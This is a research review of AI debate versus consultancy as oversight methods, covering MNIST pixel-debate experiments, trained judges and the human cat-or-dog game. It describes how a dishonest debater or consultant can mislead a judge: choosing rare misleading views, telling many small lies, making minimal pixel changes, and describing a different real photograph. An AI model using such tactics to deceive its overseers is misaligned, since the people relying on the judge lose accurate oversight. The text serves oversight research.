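In a debate, the first agent also names a class, but it chooses only two of the four cells. An opponent chooses the other two and tries to minimize the judge's probability for that class. The agents either alternate, revealing one cell per turn over four turns, or take one turn each and reveal two cells at a time. The first agent calculates the judge's final probability for each of the ten classes under minimax play and names the class with the highest. This calculation is exact for a fixed judge.

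The follow-up's agents name whatever class the judge will score highest, whether or not it is true, but none is told to lie. An AI system trained to win a judge's approval would be in the same position. Irving and colleagues, by contrast, assigned one debater to lie. In studies of text-based consultancy, such as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, researchers assign the consultant the right answer in some cases and a wrong one in others.

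There are therefore two things to measure. Selection accuracy is how often the first agent names the true class, and judge accuracy is how often the judge ranks the true class highest after seeing the four cells. The follow-up treats selection accuracy as the main result, because under the original proposal a user can take the trained agent's answer without holding a debate. An earlier research agenda from 2026, *my personal research agenda version 1*, argues for the same measure, on the grounds that the opponent is there to shape the first agent during training and only the first agent's answers matter afterwards.

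The pictures came from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, each in an ordinary and a whitened version. Whitening gives every class the same average picture and the same correlations between pixels, so a classifier that only adds up weighted pixel values does no better than chance. The remaining clues lie in more complicated patterns. Whitened pictures are still no harder to classify when every cell is visible. An ordinary network identified 99.74% of the whitened digits, compared with 99.24% of the originals, and 97.00% of the whitened clothes, compared with 90.51% of the originals. This is probably because each class goes through its own transformation, which leaves traces a network can learn. Whitened pictures are therefore artificial, but useful here because a few cells can mislead the judge badly.

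### A judge that has seen only random views

A frozen judge, like the one in the 2018 experiment, trains on random evidence and then never changes. The table gives the percentages of correct answers with a frozen judge when every agent plays at full strength and debates last four turns.

| Pictures | Judge, one random view | Judge, all views averaged | Consultancy | Debate, selection accuracy | Debate, judge accuracy |
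|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.59 | 93.53 | 90.44 | 95.30 | 89.86 |
| MNIST, whitened | 57.99 | 94.73 | 71.95 | 93.32 | 75.76 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 66.66 | 79.41 | 72.59 | 79.61 | 77.40 |
| Fashion-MNIST, whitened | 55.61 | 72.50 | 50.62 | 73.56 | 64.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.30 | 49.09 | 40.86 | 47.83 | 42.88 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.04 | 44.35 | 31.53 | 40.33 | 33.34 |

Consultancy has only one column because its two measures are always equal. The consultant names the class that the judge ranks highest on the view it shows, so its answer and the judge's are either both right or both wrong.

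On ordinary MNIST, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 60.59% to 89.86%, and a single agent raised it to 90.44%. Letting an informed agent choose the cells is therefore enough to explain the whole improvement on these digits, and the opponent contributed nothing to it. The debate result looks much like the 2018 rise from 59.4% to 88.9%, though the games and measures differ.

The opponent improved the first agent's answers, which were right for 95.30% of the digits. The earlier agenda had reported accuracies of about 95% for debate and 90% for consultancy on MNIST as support for the approach. Results on the other datasets seem to favor debate even more. On whitened MNIST, consultancy fell to 71.95% while debate stayed at 93.32%. On whitened Fashion-MNIST, the judge was right 50.62% of the time with the consultant, less often than when it was shown one randomly chosen view.

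Almost every picture contains four cells that would lead the judge to the right answer, so the consultant didn't fail for lack of good evidence. The follow-up also tested a helper that showed whichever four cells made the judge most confident in the answer of a classifier that had seen the whole picture. With this helper, the judge was right on 99.74% of the whitened digits and 96.83% of the whitened clothes. The consultant doesn't show such cells when four others make the judge more confident in a wrong answer.

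An invented example shows how this happens, and how an opponent can prevent it. Suppose the picture is a 4, and the judge gives these probabilities:

| | Probability of a 4 | Probability of a 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged over all views | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| On the most favourable view | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| After a debate about that class | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The consultant names 9 because one of the 58,905 possible views happens to make the judge slightly more confident in a 9 than any view does in a 4. The first agent can't produce that view in a debate, because it chooses only two of the cells and the opponent won't reveal the others. It would end at 0.10 if it claimed 9, so it claims 4.

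The example also shows why the two measures differ in a debate. After the opponent reveals its cells, the judge might give 0.45 to the correct digit, 4, and 0.50 to 7. The judge's top class would then be wrong, but the first agent would still have correctly answered 4, because any other claim would have left it worse off.

### Averaging instead of debating

The averaged column in the table gives results for a method that uses no agents. The judge classifies all 58,905 views, and the answer is the class with the highest average probability. This method beat consultancy on all six datasets and debate on three. Full-strength debate scored between 4.0 points below averaging and 1.8 points above it.

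The agents also run the judge on all these views when they search for their best moves, so the objection that averaging evades the four-cell limit, because the views together cover the whole picture, applies to debate too. The 2018 debaters also searched by running the judge, 60,000 times in each six-pixel game. Irving and colleagues didn't report an average over random selections, so it is unclear how close their judge could have come to 88.9% without any debate.

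Because debate barely improves on the average, the follow-up concludes that the opponent mostly acts as a regulariser, a restraint that keeps the first agent away from rare views on which the judge is badly wrong. If this is right, debate should beat consultancy by roughly as much as consultancy falls short of the average. The published figures allow a check, in percentage points of selection accuracy:

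| Pictures | Consultancy falls short of the average by | Debate beats consultancy by |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| MNIST, whitened | 22.8 | 21.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, whitened | 21.9 | 22.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 12.8 | 8.8 |

Debate and averaging score about the same on most datasets. This doesn't prove that they get the same pictures right, and on MNIST debate gained somewhat more than it needed to make up the loss. But if the opponent contributed much beyond restraint, debate should have scored well above the average on at least one dataset, since the helper's results show that much higher scores were possible.

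### Agents that hold back

If the consultant goes wrong because it searches too well, a less thorough consultant should be more honest. The follow-up tested this with quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a way to stop an AI system from pursuing an imperfect goal to extremes. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions that seem reasonably safe, for instance the actions a person might take. It ranks them by how well they serve the goal and picks one at random from the best fraction *q*. If *P* is the base distribution and *P_q* the quantilizer's, then for any cost that is never negative,

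$$P_q(a)\le\frac{P(a)}{q}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \mathbf{E}_{P_q}[\text{cost}]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbf{E}_{P}[\text{cost}]$$

In the image game, the base distribution is a random view. Suppose six of the 58,905 views of a picture would badly mislead the judge. A full-strength consultant might show one of the six every time, but a consultant that picks at random from its best 10% of views would do so at most about once in a thousand times.

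In the follow-up's version, the consultant ranks all views separately for each class *c* and keeps the best *k* for that class, a set written here as *T_k*(*c*). It then names the class with the highest value of

$$V_k(c)=\frac1k\sum_{m\in T_k(c)}p(c\mid m)$$

where *p*(*c* | *m*) is the probability that the judge gives to class *c* on view *m*. Finally it shows the judge one of those *k* views at random. With *k* = 1, this is the full-strength consultant. With *k* = 58,905, every view counts equally, so the consultant names the class with the highest average, and the evidence it shows is random. Changing *k* therefore works like a dial between the consultancy column and the averaged column. The choice of class is never random, since random labels would be wrong nine times out of ten.

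A similar setting controls how randomly the debaters play. At each turn, an agent ranks its possible moves by the outcomes they would lead to and picks at random from the best few. If both agents move completely at random, the first agent again names the class with the highest average.

As the consultant grew stronger, its selection accuracy fell almost steadily on all six datasets, by 3.1 points on MNIST and 22.8 on whitened MNIST. No intermediate setting beat the plain average by more than 0.17 points. So here, improving the consultant's ability to choose evidence made its answers less reliable or left them about the same.

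Debate was much less sensitive, losing at most 4.6 points (on whitened CIFAR-10) between its best setting and full strength. This is a practical advantage, because a designer who doesn't know the true answers can't tell which setting is best. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found a similar contrast in reading comprehension. Judges became more accurate when they judged models trained to win debates, but not when they judged models trained to persuade without an opponent.

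Most of debate's lead disappears when each method uses its best setting. Debate was still ahead in selection accuracy on every dataset, by 2.87 points on whitened Fashion-MNIST, 1.85 on MNIST and less than one point on the other four. These leads may be slightly too large, because the follow-up chose the best settings on the same 10,000 test pictures it used to measure them, and debate had more near-best settings to choose from.

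On five of the six datasets, judge accuracy under consultancy rose at first, as the agent grew stronger and learned to avoid uninformative cells, and fell only when the agent came close to full strength. On whitened MNIST, it peaked at 79.46% before dropping to 71.95%, while accuracy under debate never exceeded 75.76%. Consultancy's best accuracy was higher than debate's on four datasets, and debate led by at most 1.16 points on the other two.

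The follow-up also matched strong agents against weak ones. A stronger opponent made the first agent's answers slightly more accurate on all six datasets in two-turn debates and on five in four-turn debates, but it made the judge's verdicts less accurate. The threat of attack improves the first agent's choice of class, but the opponent attacks using the same four cells that the judge has to read.

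### Training the judge on chosen evidence

Experiments with a frozen judge can't show whether debate works for the reason Irving and colleagues gave. Their complexity argument assumes a judge that lacks computing power but is otherwise sound, and that takes into account that two opponents chose the moves. The frozen judge makes systematic errors and treats every set of revealed pixels as randomly chosen. An opponent might protect the judge from these errors without giving it any of the help that the theory predicts.

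The follow-up therefore trained new judges on the evidence that agents chose. For each picture, the agents find their best play against the current judge. The judge classifies the cells they reveal, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability it gives the true class. The agents have no weights to train, so they search again against the updated judge. This means the judge is trained on any trick that works against it. Anthropic (2023) had earlier trained a judge alongside the debaters in text debates.

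Irving and colleagues rejected such training, and the follow-up also doesn't present it as a realistic way to supervise AI systems. The follow-up uses it to test whether debate helps a judge that has had every chance to learn how the game works.

Searching all the views after every training step would have taken too long, so the agents searched a sample of them. Each method could run the judge 1,296 times per picture. The consultant tried 1,296 random views. In two-turn debates, the first agent tried 36 pairs of cells and the opponent 36 replies to each. In four-turn debates, each agent tried six cells per turn.

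The follow-up also varied the opponent's objective. Let *p_a* be the judge's final probability for the first agent's class and *p_b* its final probability for the opponent's class.

- Under the asymmetric rule, the opponent names no class and tries to minimise *p_a*.
- Under the symmetric rule, the opponent names a class right after the first agent does, before any cell is visible. The first agent's score is *p_a* − *p_b*, and the opponent tries to minimise it.
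- Under the late-naming rule, the score is the same but the opponent names its class only after all four cells are visible.

The opponent may name the same class as the first agent, which the liar in the 2018 experiment could not do. The follow-up favors allowing agreement because, with open-ended questions, it is hard to tell whether two answers really differ.

These were the results on MNIST when the judge saw the cells but not the classes that the agents had named:

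| Scoring rule | Turns | Judge accuracy | Selection accuracy | Judge accuracy, shuffled | Selection accuracy, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | 2 | 92.30 | 92.60 | 86.98 | 91.43 |
| Asymmetric | 4 | 85.19 | 86.81 | 73.67 | 87.11 |
| Symmetric | 2 | 58.41 | 93.80 | 57.85 | 94.26 |
| Symmetric | 4 | 58.55 | 88.62 | 57.77 | 88.19 |
| Late naming | 2 | 87.83 | 88.08 | 86.80 | 92.11 |
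| Late naming | 4 | 81.35 | 84.61 | 72.48 | 86.43 |

Consultancy reached 95.79%, higher than any figure in the table. The nearest comparison is the two-turn asymmetric debate, where the first agent was right 92.60% of the time.

### When both agents name the same class

Under the symmetric rule, the first agent was usually right, but the judge was right only about 58% of the time, roughly as often as on a random view. The scoring causes this. If every rival class would lose to the first agent's class, the opponent does best by naming that class too. Then *p_a* and *p_b* are equal, and the score is 0 whatever the judge sees. Neither agent has any reason to prefer one cell to another, so the judge sees arbitrary cells and also learns from them.

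Late naming removes the problem because the opponent can't make the score 0 in advance. The opponent has to reveal cells that might let a rival class overtake the first agent's class, and the first agent has to reveal cells that prevent this. If the first agent's class still ranks highest at the end, the opponent names it and the score is 0, but by then both agents have revealed evidence that matters. The judge's accuracy rose from 58.41% to 87.83% in two-turn debates.

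### Does it help to know who revealed what?

The shuffled columns in the table come from control experiments. A debate judge receives each agent's cells in separate inputs that show who revealed them and when. The control judge receives the four selected cells with this information scrambled. If a judge's decisions depend on the debate being a contest, scrambling should lower its accuracy.

Scrambling the labels did lower the judge's own accuracy under the asymmetric and late-naming rules, by up to 11.5 points. This fits the idea that evidence is more useful to a judge who knows which side picked it. But the follow-up acknowledges a simpler explanation. The judge in these runs didn't know which class the first agent had named, so it could have used the labels only to work out what that agent was arguing for.

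Selection accuracy provides even less evidence that the contest helps. In four of the six comparisons, the first agent named the true class more often when the judge didn't know which agent had revealed which pixels. Under the late-naming rule with two turns, scrambling raised selection accuracy from 88.08% to 92.11%. Each figure comes from one training run, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign here that letting the judge follow the contest makes the agent more honest.

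The follow-up tested the more mundane explanation by showing new judges the named classes as well as the cells. The table gives the resulting selection accuracy.

| Method | Turns | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | | 94.42 | 75.46 |
| Asymmetric debate | 2 | 93.37 | 75.36 |
| Asymmetric debate | 4 | 88.91 | 65.49 |
| Symmetric debate | 2 | 94.02 | 76.23 |
| Symmetric debate | 4 | 88.29 | 67.50 |
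| Late-naming debate | 2 | 94.05 | 75.50 |
| Late-naming debate | 4 | 88.78 | 66.75 |

Scrambling now made little difference, raising accuracy in some cases and lowering it in others, by at most 2.3 points. This suggests that the earlier judges had mostly been using the labels to guess the first agent's claim. It isn't conclusive, because the judges that saw the claims also had a different network design. For the same reason, the drop from 95.79% to 94.42% under consultancy doesn't show that seeing the claim makes a judge less accurate.

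These judges almost always ended up agreeing with the first agent, and judge accuracy was within 0.13 points of selection accuracy in every debate. The agent names whichever class the judge will score highest, so a judge that believed every claim equally would give it no reason to name the true class. But training penalizes the judge for scoring false claims highly, so the judge learns to score them lower whenever the visible cells allow it to. The agent then avoids most false claims, so its claims are usually true. The false claims it still makes are the ones the judge can't distinguish from true ones with four cells.

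The results depended heavily on what the judge was trained to predict. In another design, the judge decided only whether the first agent's claim was correct, instead of naming the class itself. The judge's training errors fell steadily, but in ten of thirteen runs the first agent ended up naming the true class about 10% of the time, as random guessing would. The best run reached 20.4%. The judge probably learned to reject every claim, which was usually accurate once the agents were mostly wrong, but gave them no incentive to become right.

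### Does the advantage disappear for the right reason?

In the runs where the judge saw the claims, no debate clearly beat consultancy. The largest lead in the table is 0.77 points, for symmetric debate on whitened Fashion-MNIST, and chance could produce a gap that size between two training runs on 10,000 test pictures. In a separate run on CIFAR-10, where both methods searched only 144 views, two-turn debate led by 45.99% to 44.94%, which by the follow-up's estimate is not statistically significant. The lack of a clear lead is the best evidence for the view that the opponent mainly protects a judge from its own errors, because training removes many of those errors and so reduces the need for an opponent.

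Whitened Fashion-MNIST shows the change most clearly. Consultancy's selection accuracy was 50.62% with the frozen judge and 75.46% with a trained one, while two-turn debate went from 73.30% to between 75.36% and 76.23%. Training the judge raised consultancy's accuracy slightly more than adding an opponent had. The frozen and trained runs used different networks and different amounts of search, so the exact gains aren't comparable, but those differences don't easily explain a rise of 25 points.

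However, the sampled search weakens this evidence and probably puts debate at a disadvantage. With trained judges, four-turn debates did worse than two-turn debates by about 5 points on MNIST and 9 on whitened Fashion-MNIST. The follow-up found no clear explanation. With the frozen judge and exact search, the two lengths had differed by at most 0.32 points on any dataset. This suggests that four-turn debates did worse because six candidate cells per turn are too few to play them well, not because they were longer. If so, 36 pairs may also be too few for two-turn debate, which might have done better with a full search. The consultant, by contrast, could choose the best of 1,296 complete views.

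Debate has another handicap, because the opponent picks half the cells and picks them to mislead the judge. A trained judge could ignore those cells if necessary, but it would then have two useful cells where the consultancy judge has four. On ordinary MNIST, the opponent may also be able to waste its turns. The follow-up hides a cell by setting its pixels to 0, the value of black, so revealing empty background probably gives the frozen judge no information. The follow-up defends giving both methods the same number of cells, arguing that a good method should get more out of the same amount of information. It suggests trying three cells for the first agent and one for the opponent, which would show how much the opponent's share lowers debate's performance.

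### Would a harder task need the opponent?

Random evidence works unusually well in these pictures, which is why the plain average was so hard to beat. Four random cells usually give the judge some information about the class, and its errors vary enough between views to cancel out when it averages over many of them. But random lines from a long book would rarely help anyone answer a specific question about it, and averaging many readers' guesses from such lines might only reinforce a common mistake. An opponent that just kept an agent close to random evidence would be of little use with the book.

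The complexity argument also predicts that an opponent helps only with certain kinds of question. A consultant can help if the judge can check some piece of evidence directly. An opponent helps further when the evidence is convincing only because no reply defeats it. In a two-turn image debate, that would mean there are two cells that lead the judge to accept a class whichever two cells the opponent adds. The follow-up found no sign that this test works better for images than letting one agent pick four cells. This is plausible for handwritten digits, where the right four cells are enough for the judge and there is nothing to rebut.

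The follow-up recommends that future experiments first check whether a consultant gains by lying. If the judge already rewards honesty most, an opponent has little to correct, and any difference between debate and consultancy will mostly reflect details of the training. By that standard, MNIST with a trained judge is a poor test, because the consultant names the true digit about 95% of the time. Whitened Fashion-MNIST is a better test, since a quarter of the answers are still wrong, but debate didn't help there either.

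An opponent might help more if the judge were larger. All the judges in the follow-up were small convolutional networks, which may have lacked the capacity to follow a debate. There is some evidence for this from language models. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. If image judges have a similar threshold, the follow-up's networks may fall below it.

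## What happens when the debaters may also talk about the hidden image?

In the games so far, a debater could mislead the judge only by claiming a false class. Irving and colleagues also designed a version for people, in which the debaters can say anything about the picture and the judge can be sure of only one pixel from each debater.

### Cat or dog

Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge can't see. One argues for cat and the other for dog. Irving and colleagues recommend choosing the sides at random, because people may prefer to tell the truth, and the game tests nothing unless one debater has to lie. The debaters talk freely and may make things up. They can also draw rectangles on the photograph. The judge sees only the rectangles, on a blank background, so a debater can point to a place without showing what is there. Each debater may reveal one pixel during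 the whole game. At the end, the judge decides who is telling the truth.

OpenAI built a website for the game, and the archived code of *Single pixel debate game* includes an image search that uses Flickr. The site handled the rectangles and pixels, while the players talked in the same room or over a separate text channel. People played all three roles because AI systems could not yet argue in words.

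A single pixel of a photograph is almost worthless as evidence, because a green pixel might come from an eye, a lawn or a toy. The debaters therefore argue in words and the pixels are used to check their claims, whereas in the digit game they could argue only by revealing pixels.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which Alice, this time the honest debater, argues for a cat and Bob has to argue for a dog. Alice draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob needs another explanation for the green, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and Alice has pointed to a blade of it. Alice draws a thin rectangle around the same spot and replies that a blade of grass would continue, so there should be green at the top or bottom. Bob must then either say that those places are green, which is a false statement about particular pixels, or say that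 they aren't and explain why the grass stops there. They go on until they disagree about one pixel and Bob has no plausible reply left, and Alice wins by revealing that pixel.

### One check for many claims

Alice can describe far more than one pixel. Suppose she tells the judge the colours of a hundred pixels and lies about one. Bob can see the photograph, so he knows which claim is false and can win by revealing that pixel. If he reveals nothing, he in effect admits that all hundred claims are true, and the judge can treat them as if Alice had revealed all of those pixels. Irving and colleagues conclude that the real limits on the game are how long the debate can be and how much of it the judge can understand, and that the one-pixel limit is not a serious constraint.

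A judge who checked one of the hundred claims at random would catch the lie only 1% of the time. Bob catches it every time because he knows where to look and wants to win. Two good players may never need to reveal a pixel, since the threat of doing so is enough to keep their claims about colours true. Kovařík and Carey later relied on the same deterrent when they let their judge check a single feature per debate.

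The threat works only if one pixel can prove the claim false and the judge treats that one falsehood as decisive. The second condition is harder to meet with human judges than it looks. In their debates about short stories, Michael and colleagues chose not to tell judges to punish exposed lies as heavily as possible, because honest debaters sometimes make mistakes and it can be hard to tell whether someone lied. They expect the rule to become more useful as debaters get stronger. Irving and colleagues would have judges punish misleading statements that the opponent has exposed, even if the debate ends without settling the original question.

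### Evidence from informal play

Irving and colleagues played the game informally at OpenAI. They report that lying is extremely difficult when the players know how to play, and that the honest debater usually wins. They don't say how many games were played or give a win rate, and they left formal trials to future work.

They also usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because inventing a detailed lie takes a lot of mental effort. Honesty may therefore have won partly because lying is harder work, which has nothing to do with the pixels. An honest player asked about the animal's left ear only has to look at it, while a liar has to invent an ear that fits everything they have already said and won't cause trouble later. A machine might find this much easier, so the rules may hold back an AI system less well than the informal games suggest.

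*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) calls for more experiments in which people play the part of the AI systems, so that research on human judges doesn't have to wait for better machines. It also proposes that debate may amplify the judge's existing ability, correcting the mistakes of judges above some threshold and worsening those of judges below it. The paper presents this threshold as an intuition.

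### Pupils, whiskers and shades of grey

The most detailed account of the game comes from a player called Vaniver, who wrote about it within a week of its release. According to Shah's (2018) summary in *The Alignment Newsletter #6*, playing the game made Vaniver more optimistic about debate, but also worried that debate worked only because the examples were so simple.

Pupils suited the game well. If the photograph shows a cat with narrow pupils, the honest debater draws a tall, thin box around one of them. A debater arguing for a dog has to claim that the pupil is round, and draws a box closer to a square. Some pixels lie inside only one of the boxes, so the debaters must disagree about whether they are dark. Revealing one of these pixels shows whose box is right. This depends on the photograph, because cats' pupils can also be wide and round.

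Whiskers are good evidence of a cat, but Vaniver couldn't see how to prove their presence with one pixel. A whisker is a thin, slanting line, which takes many small rectangles to draw. A light pixel on that line might be white fur, or light reflecting off dark fur. Its relation to dozens of other pixels is what makes it part of a whisker, but the players can reveal only two pixels in total.

Liars could also keep each lie too small to be worth checking. Suppose a liar calls a light grey pixel medium grey. If the honest debater reveals it, the judge sees a grey square and can't tell which description is right. Revealing it also uses up a pixel that the honest debater may need to expose a bigger lie later. In one of Vaniver's games, a player revealed a dark grey pixel (brightness about 64 on a scale from 0 to 255) and called it part of a pupil. The opponent revealed a neighbouring pixel from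 the real pupil, with a brightness of about 8. The first player had told the truth about the colour and lied only about which part of the image the pixel belonged to.

Small lies can add up if the judge doesn't treat one exposed lie as decisive. Suppose a liar tells ten lies, and each multiplies the judge's odds that the image shows a dog by 1.3. Together they multiply the odds by about 14. If the honest debater exposes one lie and the judge ignores only that claim, the other nine still multiply the odds by about 11.

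Vaniver also suggested a systematic way to lie. The liar could turn the photograph into a picture of the other animal, keeping the largest change to any pixel as small as possible, and then describe the altered picture. The liar's description would be consistent, and no single pixel would differ from it by much. This is a greater threat if the judge is a neural network, since tiny changes to many pixels can make a network misclassify a picture. A person would usually still see a cat after such changes, so fooling a human judge should take larger ones, which are easier to expose.

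### When the debaters agree on every pixel

Revealing a pixel can settle an argument only if both debaters agree on what its colour would mean. If they agree that a dark pixel at a certain spot would be the animal's nose, but disagree about whether the spot is dark, revealing the pixel ends the dispute. But if the photograph shows a cat with dark fur, the liar can admit that the cat's nose is dark, claim that it is part of a dog's chest, and place the dog's nose somewhere else. The liar has said nothing false about colour, so the honest debater can't refute the claim by revealing a pixel.

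Some useful claims are about animals in general rather than the photograph. Vaniver once won an argument for a cat by pointing out that it had tortoiseshell colouring, which dogs can't have. A judge who didn't know this would have had to take Vaniver's word for it, and a dishonest debater could have invented a similar fact about dogs just as confidently. In another game, which Vaniver judged, both debaters agreed that the animal had a colouring found only in dogs. The one arguing for a cat apparently didn't know what this implied. Leaving a claim unchallenged is therefore a meaningful concession only if the debater understands what the claim implies.

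In the hardest case, the players had a drawing that could pass for either animal. One debater sincerely thought it was a cat and the other a dog, but both believed they had been assigned to lie, so the first argued for dog and the second for cat. They could agree on where the ears were and how pointed they were, and still disagree about whether ears like that belonged to a cat. Vaniver expected such disagreements to be common where debate would be most useful, such as in deciding whether a new drug does more good than harm.

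Irving and colleagues suggest a way to handle many pieces of evidence. One debater summarizes all of it, and the other may challenge any part, until the dispute narrows to a single point. They say this works perfectly if the pieces combine by something as simple as addition, but they don't know whether it works in general. The method would not help with the drawing if the debaters agreed about every part but disagreed about the whole. Irving and colleagues also want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that it is justified. Admitting ignorance would be sensible for an ambiguous drawing, but the cat-or-dog game doesn't allow it.

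### Would exact colours solve the problem?

Readers who replied to Vaniver proposed stricter rules, under which debaters state exact colour values instead of impressions such as "medium grey" and the judge rules against anyone who stays vague. AI debaters trained under these rules would learn to be precise. One reply added that listing many exact values only has to raise the chance that the truth wins, even if it exposes no clear lie, because training would build on that advantage.

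Stating exact brightness values answers the objection about small lies, at least if the judge punishes any false value. Revealing one pixel shows whether a claimed brightness of 64 is correct. This also covers lies about contrast, since a false claim that one spot is lighter than another must misstate at least one of the two values. In the extreme case, both debaters could read out the entire picture. Only the honest debater could then point to a false pixel in the other's version.

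Debates get long if the debaters can only state pixel values and not their impressions of the image. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels takes 30,000 numbers to describe, three for each pixel's colour, and a human judge who heard them all still wouldn't see a cat. Vaniver replied that impressions are a legitimate way to compress a picture, because the judge's time is scarce in the intended uses of debate. A strict ban on impressions would even rule out Alice's opening claim that a certain spot is the cat's eye.

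Exact values also don't settle what the pixels mean. The reader who had proposed them agreed that the judge needs enough expertise to assess a disputed inference. An honest debater might supply some of that expertise, for instance by citing a textbook passage, but the reader had no solution for cases where that isn't possible. When debaters are sincerely uncertain, one suggestion was that they give probabilities and argue for those, but the reader found little in the 2018 paper about what such a debate would look like.

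### A judge who gets only words

By 2025, AI models could hold such debates themselves. In *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) had models that can see pictures argue before a language model that can't. This judge received none of the image's pixels and instead read the question, each debater's description of the picture, and two rounds of argument.

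The four debaters were open models with about 7 billion parameters each: two versions of Molmo, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. The judge was a text-only Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Although it could not process images, it probably reasoned better than the smaller debaters.

Adhikari and Lapata first asked every model every question, and held debates only where two models had given different answers. Each model defended its own answer, and the one that was wrong had usually just misread the picture, whereas in the cat-or-dog game one player knows the truth and has to argue against it. In multiple-choice questions both debaters could be wrong, so the judge could reject both answers.

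The questions came from three public tests. MME has yes-or-no questions about what a picture shows, MathVista has mathematical problems based on figures, and MMMU has college-level questions from many subjects. In the consultancy condition, a single model defended its answer against probing questions from the same judge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on questions where each model disagreed with another.

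| Model | Model alone | Judge after debate | Judge after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7 | 59.3 | 46.5 |
| Molmo-D | 37.7 | 58.7 | 51.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2 | 58.6 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0 | 60.5 | 59.9 |

The models' own scores are low because the table leaves out the questions they agreed on. Choosing one of the two debaters at random would have given the right answer about 42% of the time, the average of the first column, so the judge clearly did better than guessing.

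The large gains at the top of the table are less impressive than they look, because Molmo-O's opponent was usually the better model and a judge could have improved on Molmo-O just by siding with it. Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest of the four models, is a harder test. Debate scored 5.5 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL alone, but only 0.6 points higher than consultancy. Qwen2.5-VL took part in about 4,200 disagreements, so each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, and the lead over consultancy could be due to chance. When one debater was much more accurate than the other, as with Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo-O on MME, the judge's verdicts were less accurate than the stronger model's own answers.

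Adhikari and Lapata also found that in consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL convinced the judge much more often than it was right. In debate, the two rates were close. Part of this difference arises because a judge can believe every consultant, but at most one of two debaters who contradict each other can win. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so together they can't win more often than they are right.

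The verdicts were still good enough to learn from. Adhikari and Lapata trained several models on the judge's reasoning and tested each on a set of questions left out of its training. Training on reasoning from debates improved the overall score of LLaVA-1.5, a weaker model that had not taken part in them, from 56.0% to 62.3%. Training on reasoning from consultancies lowered it to 50.4%.

### Does the judge need guaranteed evidence after all?

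The study shows that a judge can learn something about a picture from contradictory testimony, even with no means of checking it. This is compatible with Irving and colleagues' remark about the coin that nobody uncovers, because the debaters in that example have opposite interests and can lie equally well, whereas Adhikari and Lapata's debaters were mostly mistaken. A careful reader can find signs of a mistake, and Adhikari and Lapata instructed the judge to look for them. It had to rate each observation for relevance, plausibility and credibility, and check whether it agreed with the same debater's description of the picture. In one verdict, on a question about cars and minivans, the judge marked down a debater whose own description had mentioned only clouds and sky.

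A deliberate liar could avoid this. To argue that a cat is a dog, it could find a real photograph of a dog and describe that instead. Its testimony would be detailed, relevant and consistent, because it would be a true account of a different picture. A judge who can't see the image would have no reason to prefer an honest description of the cat. Vaniver had suggested giving human liars a similar aid, a search for the most similar real photograph of the other animal, to reduce their disadvantage. Even one guaranteed pixel would matter against such a liar, since the two photographs must differ somewhere.

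A judge can check some claims without seeing the picture. For example, once the debaters agree on the numbers in a figure, the judge can do the calculation itself. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the judge's own knowledge and reasoning. The study never had the judge answer from only the question and the two descriptions, so it is hard to tell how much the arguments added.

Revealing two pixels would have settled one of the sample debates. The picture was a map of the United States, shaded by the number of hospital beds per person, and the question compared New Jersey with Georgia. The debaters agreed that a darker shade meant more beds. In the first round, one said that Georgia was darker and the other said that New Jersey was. In the second round, they swapped, so each contradicted itself and a consistency check couldn't show which debater was right. But they disagreed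 only about which state was darker, as in the dispute over pupils, and comparing one pixel from each state would have resolved that.

Elasky and colleagues found a related limit in their debates about code and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Whether debate helped depended partly on whether the judge verified criticisms or simply trusted the critic, and more capable models tended to verify more. A blind judge can verify the reasoning in a criticism but must trust any claim about the image.

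Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model can mislead their judge with a false description, and they suggest letting future judges see part of the image. That may not be enough. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) cites earlier findings that judges able to see images tend to prefer the more informative of two answers even when it contradicts the picture. On one benchmark, giving such judges the image raised their accuracy by less than 5%. A revealed pixel can deter a debater from lying only if the judge gives it more weight than a fluent explanation of why the pixel doesn't matter.

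## What does the toy setting fail to capture?

Irving and colleagues presented the digit game only as a start. They described it under the heading "Experiments: proposed and preliminary" and concluded that they had demonstrated "only a basic experiment for MNIST images", while debate in natural language was still a proposal. They simplified the game on purpose, since they could hardly have measured anything in 2018 otherwise, but the simplifications don't all push the result in the same direction.

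| Simplification | Likely effect on the honest side |
|---|---|
| The judge lacks information, not ability | Helps it |
| Evidence is certain, tiny and free to check | Helps it on the whole |
| One agent has to lie | Hurts it, but guarantees that somebody argues for the truth |
| The debaters search instead of learning | Probably hurts it, but hides whatever can go wrong in training |
| The judge learned from correct labels and has no human biases | Helps it |
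| There are ten possible answers, one of them right | Helps it |

Later experiments have removed most of these, usually a few at a time and nearly always in text.

### The judge lacks information, not ability

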